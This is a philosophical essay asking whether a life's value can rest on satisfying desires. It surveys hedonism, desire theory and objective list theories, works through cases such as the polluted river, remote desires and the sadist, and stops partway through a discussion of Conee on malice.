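# Can the Value of a Human Life Rest on Satisfying Desires?

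## What is being asked when we ask what gives a life its value?

In philosophy, well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists in. One answer, exceptionally popular over the past century, especially among economists, is that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, counts this desire theory among the leading views and notes that some writers think it the dominant one. Critics find it far too permissive. A sadist, or someone who wants only to count blades of grass, may get what he wants, but many people doubt that such lives are good. If they are not, well-being needs some other basis, and perhaps ethics does too.

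The phrase "the value of a life" covers more than well-being. *The Contested Value of Life* explains that officials put a figure on a "statistical life" when they do not yet know which people a rule or a budget will affect. It compares this with a much older kind of judgement, that of Solon in Herodotus, who would call no man fortunate until he had ended his life well. Solon's concern is fairly close to well-being, while the price of a statistical life is far from it.

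### Three questions about one life

The question is how good a life is for the person living it, which differs from other kinds of goodness. Roger Crisp points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. Well-being can also be negative. If someone is in terrible agony that will never end, her life is worse for her than no life at all.

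A different question is how much her living adds to the world. *Welfare and Contributory Value* (2008), a short blog post, considers the simplest way of connecting the two, which it labels crude aggregation, the view that the value of the world is just the sum of how well all the lives in it go. The post rejects this view, partly because it leads to the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. (Some philosophers accept that conclusion.) Without crude aggregation, something can be good for a person without making the world better. If the average level of well-being matters, one more mediocre life may add nothing, though the person is glad to have it. If it matters what people deserve, an unrepentant murderer's happiness is good for the murderer but makes the world worse.

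G.E. Moore, writing in 1903, thought the phrase "good for" was confused. He argued that when I call a pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my getting it is good. Crisp replies that Moore has assumed what he set out to prove, that "good" alone is enough for every judgement of value. The example of the happy murderer gives a further reason to side with Crisp. The murderer's happiness can be undeserved only if he benefits from it, so anyone who thinks it bad that he is happy needs a way to say that his happiness is still good for him.

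We may also be asking about the worth of a person, the importance she has in her own right, whether or not her life is going well. Dworkin (1993), in *Life's Dominion*, observes that most people, and the law, treat the murder of a depressed, disabled and misanthropic man in his eighties as just as heinous as the murder of someone younger, healthier or more useful to others. Neither the man's well-being, which is low, nor his usefulness can explain that conviction. Dworkin also points out that people who hold human life sacred do not generally believe that more lives are better, so they are not thinking of lives as contributions to a total.

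The question of what gives a life its value can have three different answers for the same person. *The Happy Immoralist* (Cahn 2004) describes Fred, an imaginary man who has pursued fame, wealth and a reputation for probity, and has obtained all of them by treachery and luck. He has no interest in friends or truth, has no worries, and enjoys hearing people praise his high moral standards. If contentment or success is the measure, Fred's life is going extremely well for him. His life probably makes the world worse overall, given the losses of the people he betrayed, and worse still if undeserved contentment is bad in itself. His worth as a person is the same as anyone else's, and killing him would be as serious a murder as killing an honest man.

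In *The Unhappy Immoralist*, Murphy objects that Cahn has assumed Fred is happy, which is the point in dispute. Plato's Socrates held that an immoral man, even a powerful tyrant, is happy only in the sense that ignorant people give the word. Murphy may be right about Fred, but the objection is itself an answer to the question about well-being. Socrates' claim that wickedness is bad for the wicked man is surprising, and it would not be if "bad for him" meant only "immoral" or "bad for everyone else".

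### Parfit's three families of theory

Most modern writers sort theories of well-being as Derek Parfit did in a ten-page appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, calls this scheme orthodox and partly credits Parfit with making well-being a field of its own. Heathwood also explains the word "makes" in the appendix's title. House fires generally cause people to be worse off and clean water causes them to be better off, but only through their effects. Parfit was asking which things are good or bad for a person in themselves. One of Parfit's cases, in which other people deceive someone who never finds out, shows how the three families of theory in his scheme differ.

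Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern advocate, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Hedonists use "pleasure" broadly. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) mentions quenching a fierce thirst, hearing music, working out an intellectual puzzle, reading a tragic play and knowing that one's child is happy. It is hard for hedonists to say what unites these, but all of them are experiences, and hedonists hold that only experience affects well-being. Hedonism therefore implies that a deception does a person no harm if it never comes to light and never changes how her life feels to her.

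Desire theory is the view that well-being consists in the satisfaction of one's desires. A desire is satisfied, in this sense, when the thing wanted comes about, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or know that it has happened. So if a woman wants other people not to deceive her, and they do, she is worse off, however cheerful she remains. Desire theorists disagree about which desires count. Actual-desire theories count the desires a person has, while informed-desire theories count those she would have if she had full information and made no errors of reasoning. Most desire theorists count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her skiing trip. She has to cancel the trip, and then it snows. Her desire is satisfied, but she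 gains nothing. Counting only intrinsic desires handles this case well, though Heathwood is not sure that the restriction is free of trouble. A father may want top marks on his son's report card only as a means, yet it seems good for him when they arrive.

Objective list theory is the view that certain things are good or bad for people whatever their attitudes to them, and "objective" means only this independence from attitudes. Parfit's example list of goods includes knowledge, moral goodness, rational activity, an awareness of real beauty, developing one's abilities, and having children and bringing them up well. His list of bad things includes betrayal, manipulation, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, and sadistic pleasure. On this view, a deceived person is worse off whether or not she minds. Parfit did not choose between the families of theory. He ended by raising a further possibility,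 which philosophers now call a hybrid theory, that a life is improved only by worthwhile things that the person also wants or enjoys.

### Good things and good-makers

Parfit's three families of theories blur the distinction between what is good for people and why it is good, and seeing this flaw helps with much of the later argument. *Classifying theories of welfare* (Woodard 2012) makes this complaint and credits the distinction to Crisp. "Hedonism" sounds like an entry on a list of good things, while "objective" sounds like part of an explanation of why they are good.

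Two people who agree that pleasant experiences are good for us, and that nothing else is, could still disagree about the good-maker, the feature that explains why something is good for a person. In Crisp's example, a hedonist thinks a pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant, while a desire theorist thinks it is good because the person wants it. Woodard adds that someone could hold that pleasure is good because Dionysus made it so. Presumably nobody holds this view, but it shows that agreement about which things are good for us leaves largely open why they are good.

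Economists' idea of welfare changed during the twentieth century. A.C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness and used people's desires, expressed in money, to measure them indirectly. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists gave up the belief about consciousness and came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences. They could keep much the same measurements while changing what those measurements were supposed to measure.

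The distinction also explains why this literature contains so many peculiar imaginary people. Nearly everyone wants and enjoys most of the things on a typical objective list. As Heathwood remarks, the theories therefore agree on how well most actual lives are going and disagree only on why. To find a life they would rate differently, philosophers have to imagine someone whose desires are separated from the enjoyment and the objective goods that usually accompany them.

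One underlying dispute is whether people want things because the things are good, or whether things are good because people want them. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sides with Aristotle, who wrote that desire follows opinion and not the other way round. We want to write a great novel because we think it would be a fine thing to do, and it would be odd to think it fine because it would satisfy our desire to do it. Spinoza held the opposite view. Parfit sets out both explanations for deception, that it is bad for people because they do not want it and that they do not want it because it is bad for them. On pain, he leans towards the desire theorist. Patients who have taken certain drugs report that their sensations have not changed but that they no longer mind them, and we would call such drugs effective painkillers. This suggests that pain is bad because people dislike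 it. Possibly neither order of explanation holds in every case, and a theory that is right about pain could be wrong about the value of writing a novel.

### What a "more robust" basis could mean

People who want something more robust than desire may want any of three things.

People who ask what gives a life its value may want a stable basis, one that does not shift with whatever someone happens to want. Crisp describes an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub, and who holds a gun to his own head, wanting to pull the trigger to get back at her. It is hard to believe that what is good for him changes as fast as his temper. Informed-desire theory provides only some stability. It excludes desires that depend on a mistake, but two equally well-informed people can still want very different things, and so can one person at different ages.

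They may instead want acceptable verdicts in hard cases such as the sadist and the grass-counter. Stability does not guarantee these. A theory on which only collecting stamps is good for anyone would never shift, but it would be wrong about almost everybody. Parfit's sample list does better, since it includes sadistic pleasure among the bad things. But an objective list can also count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it at all. Many people find that as hard to accept as anything in desire theory, so how well a theory does depends a good deal on who picks the cases.

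Or they may want an explanation of why desires matter at all. *A Right of Self-Termination?*, an essay on assisted suicide, finds the answer in the importance of the person: "What's good for you wouldn't matter if you didn't matter." If that is right, it supplies an explanation but doesn't meet the other two demands. Someone could accept it and still believe that a person's good is whatever she wants, even if she wants to be cruel. Conversely, an objective list may be stable and give sensible verdicts, while its defender has no further explanation of why anyone's wants should matter.

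So an objection to desire theory on one of these counts does not by itself support a replacement that does well on another. If the objection concerns the sadist, appealing to the worth of persons may not answer it.

### From well-being to right action

A theory of well-being does not by itself imply what anyone should do. *Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) divides classical utilitarianism into three claims: our fundamental obligation is to make the world as good as we can; the world becomes better just when the creatures in it become better off; and creatures become better off just when they have a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Only the third claim is a theory of well-being, and a person can accept it while rejecting the other two. Similarly, Crisp notes that someone could have very exacting views about which lives are good and still oppose all interference with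 people who choose worse ones. He thinks John Stuart Mill came close to this position.

Even in choices about her own life, a person needs a further premise to get from what would make her better off to what she should choose. Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want all of them. You would have to leave your present life for good, but the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you would have in it. Heathwood believes that he would be better off accepting, but he would still turn the offer down, and he does not think this would be irrational.

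Welfarism, the view that well-being is the only thing that ultimately matters morally, is the most important link between well-being and morality for the debate over desire. In *Whole-Life Welfarism*, Bramble (2014) states the version that concerns value, on which something is good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. He thinks this view is popular because many philosophers find it hard to see how something that benefits nobody could be worth bringing about. Welfarists need not simply add up everyone's well-being, and some give extra weight to those who are worse off. But they have difficulty with desert. A welfarist can condemn Fred for what he did to the people he betrayed, but she cannot count his contentment as bad in itself, and she will struggle to defend a punishment that benefits no one.

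If welfarism and desire theory are both true, everything of moral importance ultimately rests on satisfied desires, including Fred's. This is a much stronger claim than desire theory alone. A desire theorist who is not a welfarist can accept that Fred's life has gone very well for him and still hold that the world is worse for it.

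## Why think a life goes well when a person gets what she wants?

Welfarism makes it more important whether desire theory is true, but it isn't a reason to believe the theory. One reason people believe desire theory is that it gives each person authority over her own life. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become either a good mathematician or a good historian, and who chooses history. Other people may rightly think he has made a mistake, since he might have misjudged his abilities, lose interest in the past, or never find a job. These criticisms all appeal to things Peter cares about. But suppose a critic objects that mathematics is a finer thing than history, and Peter has no desire to choose by that standard. Harsanyi cannot see what argument the critic could offer him.

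Harsanyi thinks imposing an outside standard on Peter is morally wrong. He also thinks it is groundless, because nobody can show that the standard is better than Peter's own. Only the second objection supports desire theory, since even someone with exacting views about what makes Peter's life good can decline to impose them on him. The example is also fairly easy for Harsanyi, because most objective lists would include room for both careers.

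Desire theory also explains why people differ in what benefits them. Friendship is good for human beings, Harsanyi writes, but it would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who did not want company and could not enjoy it, even if they understood how useful a helper can be. Among humans, friendship with a very fine person is worth little to someone who has nothing in common with him. Yet nearly everyone wants health, comfort, love, some freedom and some accomplishment, and these shared desires may be why lists of objective goods look plausible. If a strange person has no interest in one of these goods, Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that she gains nothing from it as that she gains something. This thought rests on the resonance constraint, which requires that what is good for a person be able to appeal to her in some way.

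At the same time, the theory allows that events a person never learns about can make her life go worse. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, borrows an example from Joel Feinberg. Judy spends thirty years building an institution, for the good it does and for her own glory. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her and she dies content. Many people think the collapse made her life go worse. A hedonist cannot easily agree, but a desire theorist can point out that Judy did not get what she most wanted.

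Economists had further reasons for moving from happiness to preferences. Since Vilfredo Pareto, and especially since John Hicks in 1939, they have explained behaviour by what people prefer, and have used utility functions only as a convenient way to represent those preferences with numbers. If Ann picks tea over coffee and coffee over water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent her preferences, and so can any others in the same order. Economists can observe her choices without having to measure her feelings, and what she would pay for each drink gives a rough common scale.

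The fact that preferences are convenient to measure is no evidence that satisfying them is what matters. Harsanyi also admits that choices reveal preferences only if people choose what they really prefer, and he thinks they sometimes don't. He believes ethics and welfare economics should count the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. He calls these theoretical constructs, and nobody can observe them directly, so they aren't quite the preferences that economists can measure.

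Heathwood describes a more philosophical argument for the same view. Getting what you want seems to be at least one good thing, so we can try the bolder hypothesis that it is the only one and look for counterexamples. Pleasure is not a counterexample if, as some philosophers think, enjoying an experience just is wanting to be having it. Friendship and knowledge are not clear counterexamples either, since virtually everyone wants them. The argument is only as good as the replies to the remaining cases, which is why writers on desire theory spend much of their time on those cases.

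### Harsanyi's argument against happiness

Harsanyi's argument for preferences is largely an argument against hedonism, which he calls happiness theory. People want some experiences for their own sake, but they also want to actually have success, worthwhile accomplishments and other people's love and respect. Harsanyi says we do not want to live in a fool's paradise, even one we could not tell from the real thing. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known version of this point. Harsanyi adds that pleasure often depends on an earlier desire. A fan enjoys her team's victory because she wanted the team to win, and someone who didn't care about the result wouldn't enjoy it.

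People also act for the sake of others. Parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly to make the children happy, and any pleasure they may take in it is secondary. According to Harsanyi, happiness theory has to deny this, because it holds that we do everything for our own happiness, and he finds that absurd.

This last step seems to confuse two views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological hedonism, the view that people always pursue what they think will give them the most pleasure, from hedonism about well-being. Devoted parents are a problem for psychological hedonism. Someone who holds only that well-being consists in pleasure can agree that the parents act for their children, and add that they lose some well-being by doing so. The parents are arguably a problem for Harsanyi, too. If they know all the facts and still prefer the sacrifice,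 a theory that judges their well-being by their preferences seems to imply that they have sacrificed nothing.

The fool's paradise is a better argument, but it too starts from what people want. It shows that they want more than happiness. To conclude from this that more than happiness is good for them, we must assume that what they want determines what is good for them, or is at least good evidence of it. A hedonist will reject the first assumption and may dispute the second.

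### The theory stated exactly

To test desire theory on particular cases, we need a version that gives definite answers. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, supplies one. It is an actual-desire theory, and it has three parts:

1. Whenever a person satisfies an intrinsic desire, that is good in itself for her. Whenever an intrinsic desire of hers is frustrated, that is bad in itself for her.
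2. The value of a satisfaction equals the intensity of the desire. The value of a frustration is the same number with a minus sign.
3. The value of a life for the person who lives it, or of any stretch of that life, is the sum of the values of all the satisfactions and frustrations in it.

A satisfaction, on this account, is a combination of two facts: she wants something to be so, and it is so. Both must hold at the same time. If she wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when she no longer cares for it, she has not satisfied a desire. Heathwood calls this requirement concurrence. He also suggests treating a desire as something that occurs at an instant or over a very brief interval, so that a lasting desire counts afresh in each interval. In symbols, her well-being at a time *t* is

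*W(t)* = (total intensity of her satisfied desires at *t*) − (total intensity of her frustrated desires at *t*),

and the value of her life is the sum of *W(t)* over all the times in it. How long she waited for something makes no difference. What matters is how strongly she wants it while she has it, and how long the wanting and having last together.

Lukas rejects the concurrence requirement, but one of his examples shows what it does. For years a man wanted, with an intensity of 10, to retire to Florida. By the time he retires, that desire has gone, and he mildly wants, with an intensity of 1, to live somewhere else. If past desires count, sending him to Florida is worth 10 − 1 = +9 to him, although he doesn't want to go. With concurrence, it is worth −1. Lukas replies that no real man has only two desires. He will have reasons for preferring another place, perhaps the climate, his family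 or a fear of alligators, and Florida will frustrate many desires connected with these. That is probably true of most retired people, but it makes the right answer depend on how many other desires the man has. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* offers a more direct reason for siding with Heathwood, namely that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it.

Adding up satisfactions also helps explain self-sacrifice, because the result a person most wants may give her less total satisfaction than another would. A mother may want her son's education more than any other single thing, and spend years doing work that frustrates her every day to make it possible. Heathwood can therefore agree that she chose freely and knowingly, got what she most wanted, and still made a real sacrifice. Her choice could not count as a sacrifice if her welfare depended only on which life she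 preferred.

The "intensity" in the formula is hard to define. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided to quit and has asked for medical help, but who seldom resists the urge to light up. Jack may feel the desire to smoke more keenly, and it is certainly the one he acts on. But if he could choose which of the two desires to satisfy, he would choose the desire to quit. Harsanyi concludes that utility theory should begin with preferences, since talk of stronger and weaker desires is ambiguous. Heathwood's theory also needs a definition of intensity, because Jack's score depends on which one is used.

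### The polluted river

Critics often say that an actual-desire theory cannot allow for the fact that people sometimes want what is bad for them. Heathwood's main example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river and does not know it is polluted. Drinking would make him ill, so getting what he wants would clearly be bad for him.

Heathwood answers by separating what is good or bad in itself for a person from what is good or bad for him on the whole, counting everything it leads to or prevents. He gives no figures, but invented ones make the reasoning easy to check. Suppose the man's desire for a drink has an intensity of 5. If he leaves the river alone, he stays thirsty for an hour and then reaches a clean well. If he drinks from the river, he satisfies that desire for the hour but is then ill for ten hours. During each of those hours, the illness frustrates desires with a total intensity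 of 4, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on with his walk. The two lives are otherwise the same.

| | First hour | Next ten hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He drinks | +5 | 10 × (−4) = −40 | −35 |
| He does not drink | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Drinking leaves him 30 points worse off. But if we count only the first hour, before the illness begins, drinking is better for him by 10 points. Heathwood asks his readers to compare these two short stretches of life, and it is hard to deny that the one in which the man quenches his thirst is better. The drink was good in itself for him but bad for him on the whole, as the theory implies. The theory also implies that drinking from a slightly polluted river can be better on the whole. If the illness lasted only two hours, drinking would total 5 − 8 = −3, compared with −5 for staying thirsty.

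The same calculation works when a person knows all the relevant facts. A man knows that he needs a dentist to drill his tooth, but he still wants to avoid it. If he stays at home, he satisfies one strong desire for an afternoon, but toothache then frustrates many others for weeks, including his desires for foods he can no longer eat. Heathwood adds that if the man were going to die just after the appointment whatever he did, it would be better for him to skip it and spend his last minutes on something he really wanted to do. This suggests that the desire to avoid the drill is bad to act on only because of the consequences, not because the desire itself is faulty.

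Desires that come from advertising are more complicated. Suppose that someone stays up watching infomercials and ends up wanting a Flowbee, a device that cuts hair with a vacuum cleaner, more than anything else. Heathwood thinks that such desires usually fade by the time the parcel arrives. If so, concurrence implies that she gains nothing from having it. If she still wants it but spent more than she could afford on it, the purchase may be good in itself for her but bad on the whole, like the drink from the river. If she can afford it, is glad to see it and stays glad, Heathwood says that she is better off, and that it would be paternalistic to deny this merely because we dislike how she came to want it.

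Some people will reply that this desire isn't really hers. Heathwood believes this can only mean that it conflicts with many of her other desires, which his theory already takes into account. This works for the Flowbee but seems too quick as a general answer. Thorough conditioning might leave a person with no conflicting desires, and then his theory would give no reason to discount the desire she was conditioned to have. Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to bad options, raise the same worry.

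Calculating well-being from satisfied and frustrated desires can lead to a contradiction when a person wants to be badly off. Suppose a man has two frustrated desires, each with an intensity of 3, so that his well-being is −6. Out of self-loathing, he also wants, with an intensity of 10, his well-being to be negative. If it is negative, this desire is satisfied and his well-being rises to +4. But then his well-being is not negative, so the desire is not satisfied. Heathwood answers that everyone faces this puzzle, whatever their theory of well-being, because the same contradiction arises if a man wants his frustrated desires to outweigh his satisfied ones. Whatever solves that puzzle should also solve the one about well-being.

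### Would better information give a better theory?

Ignorance can also keep a person from wanting something that would be good for her. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, but who would love it if he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who began training as a monk at a very early age and has led a sheltered life. He can stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other two lives would be like, but he might have been better off as a gardener.

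Heathwood's theory compares the satisfactions that each life would contain, not how much the monk now wants each life, so it can handle his case better than one might expect. If he would come to love the garden once he was there, his total satisfaction may well be higher outside, even though he now prefers to stay. But this answer relies on desires that the move itself would produce. By the same reasoning, it can be good for someone to acquire new desires merely because they are easy to satisfy, which is the problem raised by Parfit's case of an addictive drug in unlimited supply.

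Many philosophers have preferred an informed-desire theory, on which the monk's good is what he would want if he knew more. Harsanyi, who holds a version of this theory, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he wrongly believes it is the best one. Only medication A would cure him. Ron would prefer A if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, so Harsanyi concludes that A serves his interests. He does not infer that others may generally force Ron to take it. He thinks we have no right to forcibly stop an alcoholic from drinking, but also no obligation to buy him another drink.

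Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Harsanyi objects that a drug addict's craving might survive any amount of this, even if the addict judged after careful thought that he would be much better off without the habit. Harsanyi sees no reason why a psychological procedure should overrule that judgement.

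Peter Railton's version responds to a different problem. James Griffin had pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that it would do him no good with his present untrained palate. Railton proposed asking what a person's fully informed self would want for her as she actually is. Griffin's informed self, who loves caviar, would presumably not want it for the present Griffin.

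Heathwood objects that the informed self might despise her ignorant counterpart and wish her ill. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the person she advises. But then the theory is circular, because it explains what is good for a person by appeal to what someone who wants what is good for her would want her to get.

Harsanyi can answer Griffin without appealing to an adviser. Griffin's informed preference is only for eating caviar with a trained palate, so the theory gives no reason to serve him any now, while his palate is untrained. This seems right about caviar. But it means that each option must specify what sort of person will experience it, so the monk is choosing between being a contented monk, a practised cook and an experienced gardener. Can one person grasp all of these well enough to compare them?

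Rosati (1995) describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view. Someone deciding whether to enter religious life would have access to the points of view she would have in that life and in various secular lives, and could compare them all. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that the idea is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, outlines his argument as a series of options. Applied to the monk, it goes roughly as follows. An adviser who has not lived a life may lack knowledge that only living it can give. Suppose she lives all three. If she remembers the kitchen and the garden when she enters the monastery, she will not experience it as the monk does, because having known nothing else is part of what makes his life what it is. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she will reach a separate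 verdict in each, and it is unclear who could settle any conflict between them. Murphy (1999), who is not the Murphy who answered Cahn, quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations such theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Participants in the LessWrong discussion replied that the adviser does not have to be infallible, and that a theory may leave some pairs of lives unranked, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. This seems fair, since the monk doesn't need a ranking of every possible life, and a month in the garden would probably tell him most of what he needs to know. But the reply requires only enough information instead of full information, and desire theorists still have to explain how much is enough without choosing whichever facts give the answers they like.

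Another question is why the wants of her better-informed self should determine what is good for her. David Enoch, whose argument Sobel sets out, compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch's reading, and we want the reading to match the time. If the reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and there would be no point in improving the watch. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no point in improving her desires. Enoch thinks improving them makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for her, which her desires may track well or badly. But then she does not make things good by wanting them, and the theorist has given up desire theory.

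Sobel replies that the purpose of information is instead to ensure that a person's desires respond to what an option is really like. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. Sensible testers would have her clear her palate between samples and would vary the order in which she tastes them. They do not need a view about which flavour should win, and her liking a flavour best is still what makes it her favourite.

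This answers Enoch well when the information is modest. A taster with a clean palate is recognisably the same person with the same tastes, but an adviser who has absorbed the experience of a great many lives may not be. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, reports Rosati's worry that the desires a person would have after so radical a transformation may mean nothing to her as she is now. This is a problem for informed-desire theorists because, as Loeb (1995) observes, their theories appeal partly because they tie a person's good to her own motivation. Mariqueo-Russell mentions Dale Dorsey's compromise, which keeps what a person actually values and corrects her other attitudes to fit. This is enough correction for someone like Ron, who values his health and is wrong about a drug. It is less clear how it helps the monk, whose values come from the only life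 he knows.

Heathwood's alternative avoids these difficulties. He can show that drinking would make the thirsty man worse off without guessing what the man would want if he knew about the pollution, and without constructing an ideal adviser. If the actual-desire theory fails, it is probably not because some desires are ill-informed.

### Desires about remote things

The most serious problem comes from desires about things that never affect the life of the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and later, without Parfit's knowing, the stranger is cured. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the cure has made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. Griffin gives a similar example, about a stranger on a train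 whose ambitions he hears about and wants to see succeed. He notes that counting only informed desires doesn't solve the problem, since he may understand the stranger's ambitions perfectly well. Lukas adds odder examples. He wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime and blue to have been Napoleon's favourite colour.

Concurrence deals with some of these cases. If Parfit has forgotten the stranger by the time of the cure, he no longer has a desire for it to satisfy. But the problem returns if he goes on hoping, and it remains for Lukas's wish about the atoms, which is satisfied or frustrated while he has it. Concurrence also rules out desires that Lukas thinks should count. He imagines having won a school ping-pong championship years ago, now suspecting that someone rigged it in his favour, and strongly wanting it to have been fair. Since the championship is long over, a strict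 concurrence requirement makes its fairness irrelevant to how his life is going.

Perhaps only desires about a person's own life should count, as Parfit suggested. Lukas thinks rewording a desire gets past this restriction too easily, because Parfit could have wanted to live in a world in which the stranger is cured. Mark Overvold proposed a more precise rule, that a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be the case at a given time unless she existed then. This excludes Parfit's original desire, since the stranger could be cured whether or not Parfit existed, but it seems to allow the reworded one. Heathwood observes that it also excludes a fan's desire for her team to win, even if she hopes for this as intently as she hopes for anything about herself. It is hard to believe that she doesn't benefit at all when the team wins.

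Griffin looked instead to a person's aims. He wants both the stranger and his own children to do well, but only his children's success is one of the central ends on which the success of his life depends. Lukas tests this by making the stranger's recovery a central end of Parfit's. Parfit says some encouraging words to the stranger and sets off to enrol in medical school, but he chokes on a chicken bone and dies. Years later the stranger remembers the words, recovers from a suicidal depression and takes his medicine, which cures him. Parfit has achieved his aim but never knows it. Lukas doubts that anyone who thought the cure irrelevant in the original story will think differently now. I suspect that some people would, since the cure is now partly Parfit's doing. Still, if a granted wish he never learns about does not benefit him, it is not obvious why an achievement he never learns about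 should.

Harsanyi doubts that any special rule is needed. He thinks a sensible person will give such remote desires so low a priority that they have almost no effect on how well off she is. (He would still leave them out when adding up the utility of a whole society.) Lukas defends much the same view in detail. He accepts that the stranger's cure is good for Parfit.

Part of Lukas's defence is that, on this theory, what is good for Parfit is the combination of his wanting the cure and its happening. That combination involves Parfit, even though the cure alone does not. Shelly Kagan had argued that a benefit to a person must make some difference to the person himself, and therefore to his body or mind. Lukas answers that well-being is a matter of how good someone's life is for him, and that a life includes much that is outside his body and mind. For example, it is part of Lukas's life that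 he was in St. Louis when he wrote his paper. In the same way, it could be part of a person's life that his beliefs are true or that his desires are satisfied.

He also explains that the cure seems irrelevant because its benefit to Parfit is so small that we mistake it for no benefit at all. Over a lifetime each of us has a huge number of desires, perhaps millions, and most of the strong ones are about ourselves, our families, our work and what is happening around us. Parfit's desire about a man he met for a few minutes is just one of his many desires, and a fairly mild one.

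If we overlook the benefit in the original case only because it is small, it should become obvious when the desire is strong. Suppose a woman cares more about the number of atoms in the universe being prime than about her health, work or friends, and she will never find out whether it is. On Lukas's theory, her life may be far better for her than the life of a woman who feels and does exactly the same things in a universe with one atom more or fewer. This seems harder to accept than the original case, even though the benefit is now too large to overlook, so smallness cannot be the whole explanation.

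Heathwood defends the actual-desire theory against objections from foolish, ignorant and nasty desires, but he thinks it is probably false because of remote desires. His preferred remedy is to count only what enters a person's awareness or experience. This explains why Parfit seems to gain something only if he hears of the cure, and it implies that the fan benefits when she watches her team win. But it also implies that Judy lost nothing when her institution collapsed, and that an affair doesn't harm the betrayed husband or wife if it stays secret and affects nothing else. Those were the cases in which desire theory seemed to do better than hedonism. Heathwood concedes that if what you don't know can hurt you, desire theorists have no solution to the problem of remote desires.

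## Does cruelty benefit the person who wants and enjoys it?

A sadist's desires are seldom remote, since he wants someone to suffer, is there when it happens, and enjoys it. His satisfactions therefore still count under Heathwood's proposal to count only what enters a person's experience, and hedonists have to count his enjoyment as well. If both theories give the wrong answer about the sadist, replacing the desire theory with hedonism will not solve the problem.

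We can easily confuse two questions: whether the sadist is better off for getting and enjoying what he wants, and whether any gain to him should count when we judge what he did or decide whether to stop him. Someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second.

### Four cases

Moore imagined people who care nothing for beauty or affection and who get the greatest possible pleasure from perpetual bestiality. He thought it absurd that a hedonist would have to call this heaven and tell everyone to work towards it. Heathwood points out that we can raise the same objection against a desire theorist by supposing that these people want nothing else.

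C.D. Broad considered malice, the pleasure of thinking about someone's undeserved misfortune. He held that malice gets worse as it gets more pleasant, and that it would be bad in itself even if it never led to harm. J.J.C. Smart imagined a universe with a single conscious being, who wrongly believes that others are in terrible torment and is delighted by the thought. Smart judged this universe better than an empty one, since the deluded sadist is happy and can hurt nobody. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, remarks that Smart offered the example to support utilitarianism, but that it often has the opposite effect on readers.

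In the last case, from Fred Feldman, a terrorist hates children and wants above all to see them suffer. He devotes his life to a campaign of terror against them and succeeds.

Moore, Broad and Smart were asking what is good overall, while Feldman's case is about how good one man's life is for him. Smart's sadist still bears on well-being, because hedonism and desire theory have different implications for him. Hedonism implies that he is doing well, because he enjoys himself. But he wants other people to suffer, and no other people exist, so on the actual-desire theory his strongest desire is unsatisfied at every moment of his life. A desire theorist can add that he also wants the experience he is having, and gets it. Even so, the theory implies that his life would be better for him if his victims were real.

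### Is the sadist better off?

Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness*, defends hedonists against Broad, partly by arithmetic. Suppose Smith feels pain of intensity 1 for two seconds, and Robinson, knowing this, enjoys it at an intensity of 2, also for two seconds. A hedonist may hold that a unit of pain is twice as bad as a unit of pleasure is good. The episode is then worth (2 × 2) − 2 × (2 × 1) = 0, so she does not have to call it good. This reply works only if Smith really suffers. For malice about an imaginary misfortune, Conee suggests that we unwittingly judge what usually comes with it, such as despair, resentment and a bad character, and that we also find malice unpleasant to think about. He concludes only that Broad's objection is not decisive.

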